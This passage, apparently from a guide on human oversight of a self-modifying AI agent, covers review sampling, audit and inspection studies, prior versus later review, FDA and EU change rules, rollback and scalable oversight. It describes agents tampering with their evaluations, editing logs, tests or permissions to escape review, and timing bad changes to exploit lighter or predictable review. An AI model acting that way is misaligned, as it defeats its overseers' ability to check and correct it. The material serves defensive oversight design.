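Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, but reviewers see fewer than half as many bad changes as with the 80/20 split. The 80/20 split is slightly less precise than ignoring the score altogether, because its estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes a change with a weight of 90. An even split is nearly as precise as Neyman allocation, and reviewers see one more bad change a week than they would with Neyman. But a standard error of 15 on a true number of 20 is large, so the team would still need to pool several weeks of results.

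Neyman allocation also requires knowing S_h in advance, but S_h depends on the share of bad changes in each group, which the reviews are meant to estimate. If a team assumed its low-risk group had no bad changes, it would set S_h to zero there, and the formula would assign that group no reviews. The team would then have no review results that could show the assumption was wrong, which is the same problem as in selective feedback.

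### Where alarms fit

A team can treat the changes that set off an alarm as a third stratum. If reviewers read all of them, each has a selection probability of 1 and counts as one change, even if its risk score was low. If one of these changes turned out to be bad, giving it the low-risk weight of 90 would add 89 nonexistent bad changes to the estimate. If there are too many alarms to read, reviewers can sample them at random and weight each sampled change by the inverse of the sampling rate.

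The number of alarms varies from week to week, so the team has to decide in advance which reviews they replace. Alarms should come out of the high-risk share. In a week with 15 alarms, an even split of 100 reviews would become 15 alarms, 35 other high-risk changes and 50 low-risk changes. If alarms replaced low-risk reviews instead, the random sample would shrink in the weeks when the agent was behaving most unusually.

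### Tax audits and workplace inspections

Nobody has yet compared these splits in a field study of an agent's changes to itself. But tax authorities and safety inspectors have the same problem, and researchers have compared ways of choosing what they inspect.

Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS to replay its random audits from 2006 to 2014. For each year, a program could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000 whose true results the researchers already had. Results arrived late, so when the program chose returns for 2008, it could use only what it had learned from 2006. Each method was meant to find as much unpaid tax as possible and to estimate the average amount that taxpayers had underreported.

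The simplest targeted method, greedy selection, picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and used the model's predictions to estimate the average. A second version replaced about 10% of the choices with random ones. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorted returns into groups by predicted risk, sampled riskier groups more heavily, and applied the Horvitz–Thompson correction.

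| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error (bias) | Spread of the estimates | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Greedy with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

All three targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the differences among the three were within the margin of error. Adding some random audits therefore reduced the tax found only slightly, and it cut the bias of the estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%.

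Henderson and colleagues favour methods like Adaptive Bin Sampling because their estimates are right on average whatever the model's faults. They consider estimates without this guarantee unacceptable for many public uses. But Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates varied widely. Its typical error, including both bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with about 10% for greedy selection with some random audits. A team that trusted its model might reasonably prefer the smaller error, though it would need random reviews to know whether that trust was justified.

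Greedy selection also did better than one might expect from the argument about selective feedback. It still chose many ordinary returns, partly because the model made mistakes and the returns changed from year to year, so the model kept learning about them. But the experiment favoured greedy selection. All the methods chose at random for the first two years, which gave the greedy model a good start, and the taxpayers in a replay can't change their behaviour in response to the selections. A team with a new agent would have no such start unless it first reviewed some randomly chosen changes.

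#### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

The evidence on workplace safety comes from randomly assigned inspections. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to list the workplaces whose injury rates had been highest two years earlier. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the chosen workplaces with the others, using 16,141 cases from the lists for 2001 to 2010. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

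The researchers then used these results to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had assigned the same number of inspections differently. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the real programme. Choosing by a machine-learning forecast of injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and choosing by the forecast benefit of an inspection would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

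Most of the gain came from averaging over a longer record, since one bad year can be bad luck. A team without enough data for a sophisticated risk score might also do well by counting how often reviewers have rejected each kind of change over several months. Choosing by forecast benefit instead of forecast injuries made little difference here, but it could matter more for an agent. If an automatic test will soon catch and reverse a bad change, a human review of it achieves little.

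These are estimates, because OSHA did not try the new rules. Johnson and colleagues address two doubts in their appendix. The models gave similar benefits when the researchers trained them on the lists for 2001–2006 and tested them on those for 2007–2010, so hindsight doesn't explain the result. The researchers also checked whether a greater threat of inspection changed how workplaces behaved. Workplaces just above the cutoff for the main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards.

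That second check may not work for an agent. OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on the list, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year. An agent that can run its own risk score can calculate which side of the cutoff each change falls on.

Johnson and colleagues could make these estimates only because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random. If inspectors had always gone to the most dangerous workplaces, there would have been no comparable uninspected ones. Reviewers of an agent's changes can also choose randomly among the high-risk changes to find out whether review does any good.

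### Asking people about the uncertain cases

Henderson's greedy methods filled in the returns nobody audited with a model's predictions, at the price of bias. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, describe a way to use such predictions without that price. A model predicts every verdict, people check some of the predictions, and the estimate corrects for the errors they find:

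estimate = (1/N) Σ [f_i + (y_i − f_i) r_i / π_i]

Here N is the number of changes on the list, f_i is the model's prediction for change i, y_i is the reviewers' verdict, and r_i is 1 if they reviewed the change and 0 if they didn't. Every change contributes its prediction, and a reviewed change also contributes the model's error divided by the change's selection probability, as in the Horvitz–Thompson correction. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even when the model is bad, though a bad model makes it noisier.

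The estimate is most precise when π_i is proportional to the expected size of the model's error. This applies the principle of Neyman allocation to single changes instead of groups. For a yes-or-no question, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of a yes. A change with a 50% chance of being bad is therefore the most likely to be reviewed, and a change with a 95% chance is no more likely to be reviewed than one with a 5% chance. That makes sense for estimation but not for catching bad changes. In the running example, both goals mostly favor reviewing the same changes, because even in the high-risk group only 7.5% of changes are bad.

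Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three datasets. It needed over 85% fewer answers than an ordinary random survey to estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 US election. Most of that saving came from using predictions. Choosing the uncertain cases saved about 25% compared with a random survey that used the same predictions. The equivalent saving was 20–25% for a question about proteins and over 60% for one about age and income in census data.

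Choosing the uncertain cases could also be worse than choosing at random when the model had been trained on only ten examples, until the researchers began retraining it as answers came in. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can make estimates too noisy. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call the method brittle when the scores are noisy and propose learning the selection rule from data.

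The worst case is a model that is confident and wrong. If it gives a bad change almost no chance of review, that change gets an enormous weight on the rare occasion that someone reads it. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with random selection:

π_i = (1 − τ) × (probability based on uncertainty) + τ × n/N

The default τ is 0.5 when the model learns as it goes. With 100 reviews for 2,000 changes, this gives every change at least a 2.5% chance of review, close to the 2.8% chance that low-risk changes have under an even split.

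Bad changes are so rare in the running example that the usual confidence intervals would mislead reviewers. These intervals are reliable only for large samples. If all 20 low-risk reviews are clean and the model predicted this, the data have no variation, and the standard formula gives zero uncertainty for the low-risk group. The 14% limit is a much better description of what reviewers know.

### Changing the rates over time

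Factories have long adjusted how much they inspect to how well production is going. The usual rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which the department cancelled in 1995 in favour of newer standards. Inspectors sample each batch of goods, accept or reject the batch, and switch between three levels of inspection:

- From normal to tightened inspection, when they reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row.
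- From tightened back to normal, when they accept five batches in a row.
- From normal to reduced, when they have accepted ten batches in a row with few enough defects in total and production is steady.
- From reduced back to normal, as soon as they reject a batch or production becomes irregular.

If inspectors reject five batches under tightened inspection, they stop accepting goods until the supplier has fixed the problem. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, one of the replacements, inspectors return to normal inspection only after five good batches and once someone has corrected the cause of the defects.

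An agent's reviewers could treat each week as a batch and count it as failed if the 20 random low-risk reviews include a bad change. With five bad changes in the low-risk group, the chance of two failures in five weeks is about 3%. If the agent also started writing the 30 misleading memories a week, the chance would rise to about 52%. The rule rarely gives a false alarm, but it is slow to detect a real problem. Suspending the agent's permission to edit itself would be the equivalent of refusing further goods.

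Batches don't suit an agent that makes changes all day very well. In 1943, Harold Dodge proposed a plan for continuous production, which *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes in detail. Inspectors check every item until they have seen i good ones in a row, then check only a random fraction f. When they find a bad item, they go back to checking everything.

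If a constant share p of items is bad, the long-run fraction that inspectors check is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

With i = 50, f = 5% and p = 1%, F is 8%, or 160 reviews a week in the running example, which is already over budget. If p rose to 10%, reviewers would have to read about 1,900 changes on average before they saw 50 good ones in a row. Dodge's plan relies on inspectors doing far more work when things go wrong, which people with a fixed budget can't do. They would have to slow the agent down instead. A later version of the plan returns to full inspection only if a second bad item turns up soon after the first, but it gives less protection when quality suddenly falls.

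#### Does a clean run justify lighter review?

Ten clean weeks are weak evidence even if the agent never changes. With 20 low-risk reviews a week, reviewers would read 200 changes in that time. If 0.28% of low-risk changes are bad, as in the running example, all 200 would be good about 57% of the time. If the rate were 1%, nearly four times as high, all 200 would still be good 13% of the time.

A more basic difficulty is that these plans assume a stable process. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a process in which every item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. An agent that edits itself breaks both conditions. A single edit to how it proposes changes can alter the probability for every later change, and a bad instruction can produce dozens of related bad changes.

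Dodge calculated the highest share of bad items that his plan would let through in the long run, whatever the value of p. With i = 50 and f = 5%, that limit is about 3%. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that there is still a limit if the process isn't stable, but for the same settings it is 27%.

The higher limit comes from a process that produces only good items during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling. Inspectors see 50 good items and switch to sampling. With one item in 20 checked, an average of 19 bad items then get through before they catch one. So 19 of every 70 items, or 27%, are bad and undetected. Hryniewicz notes that critics find this unrealistic because it requires an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

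That criticism is fair for a factory, but an agent could come closer to the demon's pattern, even without intending harm. If it learns from reviewers' rejections, it improves during full review because it gets plenty of feedback. When review becomes lighter, it gets less feedback and its changes may get worse. An agent that can read the review policy could also time its changes deliberately. It would only need to know that review had become lighter, not which changes people would read.

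If a series of reviews finds nothing bad in a narrow kind of change, such as formatting edits, the team can still review that kind less often, as long as the agent's model and instructions stay the same. The team should lower the rate slowly, keep it above the minimum, and raise it as soon as reviewers find something bad. Because the total number of reviews is fixed, the reviews this frees up go to other kinds of change.

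### What each method finds, measures and misses

The figures for bad changes seen are averages for a week in which people can read 100 changes. The alarm figure assumes the invented alarm that flags 90% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. It is higher than the others because that alarm is more accurate than this section's risk score, not because alarms are better in general.

| Method | Bad changes seen, out of 20 | What reviewers can measure | What they are likely to miss |
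|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | The base rate for the whole list | Most bad changes, and almost any single disaster |
| Risk-weighted, with all reviews in the high-risk group | 7.5 | The share of high-risk changes that are bad | Everything with a low score, including new kinds of bad change |
| Anomaly-triggered | About 15 | The share of alarms that are right | Bad changes that look normal, and slow drift |
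| Even split between high-risk and low-risk changes | 3.9 | The base rate, with Horvitz–Thompson weights, and whether the score is missing things | Most bad changes in any one week, especially low-risk ones |

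## Which changes should a person see before they take effect?

Dividing up the review budget determines which changes people read, but not when they read them. A change can wait until somebody approves it (prior review), or it can take effect at once and somebody reads it afterwards (later review). Teams often treat whether to review a change and when to review it as one decision, so every change either waits for approval or is never reviewed.

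Any review takes up a reviewer's time, but only review before a change takes effect makes the agent wait. *Autonomous PR Management*, by timetobuildbob, describes an agent that proposes 20 to 40 code changes a month and has one human collaborator, who also has a day job. Most of the changes take about 30 seconds to review, so 40 of them would take about 20 minutes a month. The two built a system that lets the agent merge its own low-risk changes. They seem to have lacked a reviewer who was free at the right moment, which later review doesn't require.

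### A rule for timing

Suppose people are going to review a change either way. If the change is bad and they recognise it beforehand, it does no harm. If they recognise it afterwards, they can undo part of the harm. The benefit of reviewing first is therefore the part they couldn't have undone, and the price is the delay. Review should come first when

b·s·H > c·D

Here b is the chance that the change is bad, s is the chance that review catches a bad change, H is the harm that later review could not undo, c is the daily cost of waiting, and D is the delay in days. If b is 1% and s is 80%, an irreversible harm of $500,000 justifies up to $4,000 in delay costs, and one of $5,000 justifies up to $40.

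Two companies have published figures that give an idea of D. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that changes to one large codebase at the web company Vercel took an average of 29 hours to merge when a person had to approve every one. The average fell to 10.9 hours once an agent was approving more than half of them. At the software company Ona, Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes after a bot began approving low-risk changes, though the team also changed how it assigned reviewers.

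If prior review takes 29 hours, the $5,000 harm justifies it only when waiting costs less than about $33 a day, but that limit rises to about $340 a day if review takes 2 hours 49 minutes. A team whose reviewers respond quickly can therefore justify reviewing many more changes before they take effect.

The other quantities vary too. Changes flagged by the alarm in the earlier invented example have a 15% chance of being bad, so the $5,000 harm justifies $600 of delay instead of $40. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $50 million disaster justifies $4,000 of delay. Nobody can estimate a chance that small with much confidence, so for the worst harms it makes sense to wait unless waiting is very expensive.

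H also depends on how soon the later review happens. A bad memory that wastes $100 of work a day has cost $100 if somebody reads it tomorrow and $3,000 if they read it in a month. The rule also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate before and after a change takes effect. They may be more accurate afterward, when they can see what the change did, which is a reason to let borderline changes go ahead before review.

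### Changes to review first every time

A person can review most memories and small fixes after they take effect, because these do little harm in a day and anyone can remove them. Four kinds of change almost always meet the test for review beforehand.

A change to the tests used to judge the agent affects every later change. In the running example, 20 bad changes a week pass the tests. Suppose the tests reject half of the bad changes the agent proposes. An edit that disables them would then raise the number that get through to 40 a week. Reviewers could restore the tests later, but they would also have to retest everything the agent had accepted in the meantime. Agents may be quite likely to make such edits. Kargwal, in *Self-improving agents*, cites an experiment in which agents doing machine-learning work tried to tamper with their evaluation in about half of the episodes.

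A change to an agent's permissions can cause harm before anyone has time to reverse it. An agent that gains access to the customer database at noon could have copied it by 12:05, and revoking access would not undo the copying.

People should also review changes to the log or to how changes are selected for review. An edit that stops the log from recording certain files can keep itself and later changes out of the log, so the chance of catching it later may be close to zero and nearly all of its harm counts towards H. The same applies to edits to the risk score, the saved copies of old versions, and the list of changes that need prior review.

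The last kind is any other change that people can't undo, such as one that overwrites the only copy of the old weights. For these changes, H is the whole harm. The Claude Code team's list of paths that always need a person's approval covers some of these changes.

#### Will the list fill the budget?

A list like this tends to grow, because each incident gives someone a reason to add an entry and few people will volunteer to remove one. In time, the changes on the list could use up all the available reviews and leave none for a random sample.

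Company figures suggest that this is a real danger. At Vercel, 42% of changes still go to a human reviewer, or about 170 a week. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI alone approves 19.2% of changes, which leaves about four in five for people. In the running example, reviewing 42% of changes beforehand would mean 840 reviews a week, more than eight times the budget. The payments company Airwallex requires human review of every change, including those by AI agents, according to Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality*. To follow that policy on the same budget, the agent would have to make 95% fewer changes.

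These companies send people far more than the four kinds above, so a shorter list is possible. The most effective way to keep it short is to stop the agent from making some of these changes at all. In the experiment that Kargwal cites, attempts to tamper with the evaluation disappeared when the researchers locked it. If the agent can't write to its tests, permissions or log, people don't have to review its changes to them. But people then have to maintain all three themselves, and the agent can't fix a test that is plainly wrong.

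A team can also take a change off the list by making it reversible. Replacing the model's weights needs prior review much less often if another system keeps the old weights and the new model has no new permissions.

For the remaining changes, the team can set a limit, such as 30 of the 100 weekly reviews, and make the agent wait when it reaches the limit. If 40 changes arrive each week, the queue grows by 10 a week. After ten weeks it holds 100 changes, and a new one waits more than three weeks. The delay is annoying, but it gives the team a strong reason to lock more files or drop an entry. Without a limit, the extra reviews would reduce the number left for the random sample, and that loss is much harder to notice than a growing queue.

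The list of changes that a person must see first should name particular files, permissions or actions, because "anything relevant to safety" could describe almost any change to an agent. A precise list will miss some changes, though. For example, a memory that tells the agent where to find a colleague's password extends what the agent can do without changing its permissions, and a list of files would cover it only if it included the memory file. The team still needs risk scores, alarms and random reviews for changes like that.

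### How regulators sort changes in advance

Regulators let a company describe in advance which changes won't need review, rather than listing the changes that always do.

#### Medical devices in the United States

A company that makes an AI medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and again for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the company can ask for permission for some future changes when it first submits the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the current version, issued by the FDA in August 2025, keeps:

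- A description of each planned change, including whether software will make it automatically and how often.
- A protocol for making and testing the change, with the results it must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests deal with the risks.

A plan might let the company retrain its model on new data of the same type, or let the model accept images from another make of scanner. The plan can't change the device's intended use. If the company makes a listed change without following the protocol, it will probably need a new submission and may break the law by going ahead without one. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review, for much the same reason that changing an agent's review rules does.

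A team could write a similar plan for an agent. The plan might let the agent add up to 50 memories a week about how to use its tools, provided each one passes a test on tasks the agent hasn't seen and none mentions passwords. Reviewers would approve the plan once, and would then need to review the memories only after they take effect.

But the FDA recommends that plans include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. This suits a device with one job better than a general agent, whose most useful changes may be ones nobody thought of. The guidance allows for automatic and even continuous updates, and suggests that companies set clear boundaries for them. A plan can therefore cover thousands of edits of a few kinds, but not an open-ended search for improvements.

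#### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets these rules in a conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's intended purpose.

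The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that requires a new review. For a system that keeps learning after its release, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This resembles the American plan, but the new review is often much less independent, because the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, education and law enforcement.

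| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through without new review | Changes that the plan describes, made and tested as it requires | Changes foreseen at the first assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose |
| Needs new review | Significant changes outside the plan, and usually changes to the plan | Unforeseen changes that affect compliance or alter the purpose |
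| Who does the new review | The FDA | Often the provider |

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that rewrites its own harness might therefore end its provider's exemption without anyone at the company deciding to change the design.

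It is also unclear which changes count as substantial. CERRE describes an employer that uses the vendor's settings page to alter how a recruitment system weighs candidates' scores and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This changes no code or training data, but it might change the risks. CERRE suggests that the EU's forthcoming guidelines should cover changes to prompts, tools, safeguards and human oversight as well as to the model, which would include most of what an agent can edit. It also points out that providers can choose how much the first assessment covers, and a broader assessment lets more changes through later.

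Even a foreseen change can cause problems elsewhere. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk from surgery and a second to monitor patients on the ward. The second system raises an alarm sooner for patients the first rated high-risk. The first system's vendor then retrains it on newer data, as its plan allows, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may get worse at spotting patients in danger, even though it hasn't changed. An agent's skills and tools depend on each other in the same way, so a team that approves a kind of change in advance should also test whatever relies on the part that changes.

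### How to make later review safer

If most changes take effect before anyone reads them, people need a way to limit the damage and undo changes. They need at least a snapshot stored where the agent can't alter it, the same kind of saved copy that people can use to check the log. Kargwal, whose article appears on the site of a company that sells monitoring tools, recommends keeping the previous version with the change. For a memory, the record should also show where the lesson came from and when it applies. Otherwise, people may struggle to find other memories that came from the same mistake.

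Somebody has to be responsible for rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change is expected to watch it go live and be ready to reverse it. This rule is sensible when each change has a human owner, but the agent in the running example makes about 12 changes an hour around the clock, and nobody could watch them all.

In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of the work first. Suppose an agent answers 10,000 requests a day and a bad change makes it mishandle one in 1,000. It would mishandle ten requests a day if the change applied to all of them, but only about one every two days if the change applied to 5%. RADAR's delay before a change lands also limits damage.

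The smaller the share, however, the longer it takes to notice a problem. With 500 requests a day, the chance of seeing a failure on the first day is 39%. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 requests, or six days, for that chance to reach 95%. If each trial lasted six days, an agent that makes 2,000 changes a week would have about 1,700 of them on trial at any time. The team would have to release changes in batches, and when a batch did badly, somebody would have to work out which change was responsible.

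Early results can also mislead. Kargwal describes a re-evaluation of ReasoningBank, a system that saves lessons from an agent's past tasks. On a web-browsing benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks came in their usual order, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled them. An agent might do well with a new set of memories during a trial simply because the tasks came in a favorable order.

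#### What rollback can't restore

Rolling back a change to an agent doesn't undo what the agent did while the change was in effect. If a bad instruction leads an agent to email customers the wrong price, the company can delete the instruction and send a correction, but some customers may already have placed an order. The company also can't take back records the agent has leaked, though it may be able to restore deleted ones from a backup. People can reduce this kind of harm by delaying the agent's actions instead of its changes, for example by holding outgoing emails for an hour after any edit to the instructions that govern them.

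The other difficulty is that later changes build on earlier ones. Suppose reviewers discover a bad change a week after it took effect. If they restore the agent from the snapshot taken just before that change, they also lose the 2,000 changes made since, of which about 1,980 are good. If they remove only the bad change, some later ones may stop working. For example, a skill may call a tool that the bad change introduced, or a memory may describe a workaround that no longer makes sense.

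A compromise is to restore the old version, reapply the later changes in order, and run the tests after each one. Reviewers then read only the changes that fail. But if 5% fail, reviewers have 100 changes to read, which is their limit for the week. The tests also won't catch a later change that still works but was made in response to the bad one, such as a memory instructing the agent to be less careful because an earlier check seemed unnecessary.

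### Going back over the week's changes

Reviewers can set aside time each week to check every change that took effect without a person's approval. Looking at these changes together also gives them a chance to spot edits that are harmful only in combination.

For a team of people using AI to write code, this may be feasible. Vercel's agent merges roughly 230 changes a week without a human reviewer, and reading them at five minutes each would take about 19 hours. In the running example, 1,900 changes take effect each week beyond the 100 that people read carefully. Reading those at the same pace would take 158 hours, which is full-time work for four people. With an agent this fast, reviewers have to focus the weekly session on a sample of the changes and on the differences between this week's snapshot and last week's.

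Reviewing such an agent's changes daily instead of weekly also gives a bad change in the sample less time to do harm, and leaves far fewer later changes to untangle from it when people remove it, without adding reviews. If reviewers read a week's sample on the last day, the average change in it is three and a half days old and about 1,000 others have followed it. If they close the log each night and review about 14 changes a day, the average change is half a day old when the log closes, and about 140 others have followed it. The comparison of snapshots can stay weekly.

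## How can one human judgement cover many changes?

However a team chooses and times its reviews, people read only 100 of the week's 2,000 changes, and no person judges the other 1,900. Some AI safety researchers look for ways to make each human judgement also affect what happens to the changes that nobody reads. This is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people with limited time or knowledge guide AI systems that do more than people can check.

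A system might learn to predict what reviewers would decide. Two AIs might argue about a change until only one small point is left for a person to settle. Or an AI reviewer might handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a person. Researchers have proved theorems about debate and measured AI reviewers, but very little of this evidence comes from agents that change themselves.

### Predicting what a reviewer would say

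Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person approves each decision a machine makes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed putting the human in a counterfactual loop instead, where the machine acts on what the person would have said. For an agent's changes to itself, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a change.
2. A biased coin decides whether to consult a person. In the running example it comes up heads 5% of the time, which gives about 100 reviews a week. Christiano's own example uses a chance of one in 100,000.
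3. If the coin comes up heads, a person reviews the change, possibly days later.
4. Whichever way the coin lands, a model predicts the verdict a person would give after heads. The change takes effect only if the predicted verdict is approval.
5. The real verdicts become training data for the predictor.

Every change gets a predicted human verdict, and nobody has to wait for a reviewer. Zrnic and Candès also predicted people's answers, but they used the predictions to estimate an average. Here, the predictions determine what happens to each change.

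Suppose the predictor rejects 18 of the week's 20 bad changes. Reviewers who read a random 100 changes recognise 0.8 bad ones on average, so the predictor would stop more than 20 times as many. It would also mistakenly reject about 184 good changes a week if it had the same false alarm rate as GPT-5.6 Sol in Wang and colleagues' tests. The coin applies to rejected changes too, so reviewers would at least discover that this was happening.

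People could also spend longer on each review, such as four hours on each of ten changes instead of 24 minutes on each of 100. The system would then try to predict the result of a four-hour review for all 2,000 changes, but it would have only a tenth as many examples to learn from.

#### What random selection guarantees

A predictor trained on old reviews may fail when the agent starts making new kinds of change. Christiano's scheme never stops training the system, and uses a random sample of the changes the agent is making now. As long as the system can't predict which changes people will review, there can be no noticeable difference between those changes and the rest, so a system that behaves well on the reviewed changes must also behave well on the others.

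The guarantee disappears if the system can predict the coin, because it could then behave well only when a person was going to check. Christiano thinks most present systems don't need such strict randomness, but he values it as a method that should still work for very capable ones.

The guarantee is also about averages, and people need many reviews to measure an average when bad changes are rare. In the running example, a predictor that approved everything would be right about 99% of the time. Four weeks of reviews would probably expose it, since the chance of recognising no bad change among 400 is about 4%. But if the predictor let through two bad changes a week, reviewers would recognise one of them only about every 12 weeks. That is too little feedback to train a predictor from scratch. Christiano replies that a capable predictor can use other knowledge about people. For example, it can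 predict that someone who asked for care with some boxes would object if they were dropped, without needing examples of dropped boxes.

Even a perfect predictor would copy the reviewers' mistakes. Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, every failure is either a wrong prediction or something that would also have gone wrong with a human in charge. Reviewers in the running example miss one bad change in five, so the second kind of failure could be common.

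#### Learning from occasional rewards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In the setting it calls semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance on all of them counts.

One example is a robot that cleans an office. Its reward should depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody will do that every day. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection fairly well, and that looking for visible dirt is an easier substitute. Occasional full inspections teach it when these substitutes fail, for example when it has hidden the mess under a rug. The robot could learn only from the cleanings that get a full inspection, but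 then it would learn very slowly. The research problem is how to make it learn almost as fast as it would if every cleaning were fully inspected.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made early progress on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots by having non-experts compare pairs of short clips of the systems' behaviour. The non-experts gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

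For an agent that edits itself, a benchmark score is a quick but incomplete check, and a careful review is a more thorough one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes learning from limited feedback as most interesting when the agent asks for feedback on the attempts it would learn most from. That would be efficient for learning but a poor way to oversee an agent, because it could avoid asking for reviews of changes people would reject. Selecting changes for review at random, by a process the agent can't control, prevents this.

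### When the average is all that matters

Good average behaviour isn't enough if one change is a disaster, because the coin has only a 5% chance of picking that change. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes situations where this isn't a problem. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the agent starts making a new kind of mistake, people can correct it through training before the mistakes add up to much.

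The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with the latest feedback, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times as much total loss, so the average loss allowed per decision falls to a tenth. Researchers have proved bounds of this type for convex learning problems, which are easier to analyze. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano offers only an informal argument that something similar should hold there.

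The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining. If a new memory can waste at most $10 of somebody's time, and the system adds 2,000 memories between weekly retrainings of the predictor, those memories can cost at most $20,000. Many companies could accept that loss. If one change can leak customer records at a cost of $50 million, ρ is $50 million and the bound is too large to be useful.

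Changes that overwrite the only copy of the old weights can break the low-stakes condition in this way, and so can edits to permissions. The condition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the process that trains them, and edits to the tests, the log or the predictor break that requirement.

The formal definition also suits self-modification poorly, because it measures the loss from a bad decision as if the system made every later decision well. An edit to how an agent proposes changes can make thousands of later decisions worse, so the definition could greatly understate the loss from such an edit.

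Most of these changes are already on the list for prior review. If people review them first, or lock the files so that the agent can't make them, the remaining changes may be close to low-stakes. But Christiano warns that even then, things could deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which people understand. The agents that became less safe as they collected harmless-looking memories are a small example.

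### Reducing an argument to one step

A predictor of human verdicts is useful only if those verdicts are sound. Some changes are too long or too technical for a reviewer to judge in 24 minutes, or perhaps at all. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018 that when a question is too hard for a human to judge directly, two AIs could debate it in front of a human judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One AI writes the change, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, which calls a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version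 from the one documented. A person can settle the argument by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

Debate can quickly shorten even a very long argument. If the AIs disagree about a calculation with a million steps, the first AI states what the result should be at the halfway point, and the critic says which half contains the mistake. After 20 such rounds, one step is left.

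#### What researchers have proved

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study a version of debate in which one AI writes out all its reasoning, a second AI points to a supposed mistake, and a person judges only that step. They prove that the honest AI can win without doing much more work than the task itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

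The proof assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole argument, and that both AIs can accurately predict what people would say about any step. It leaves open what happens when people reliably get some questions wrong.

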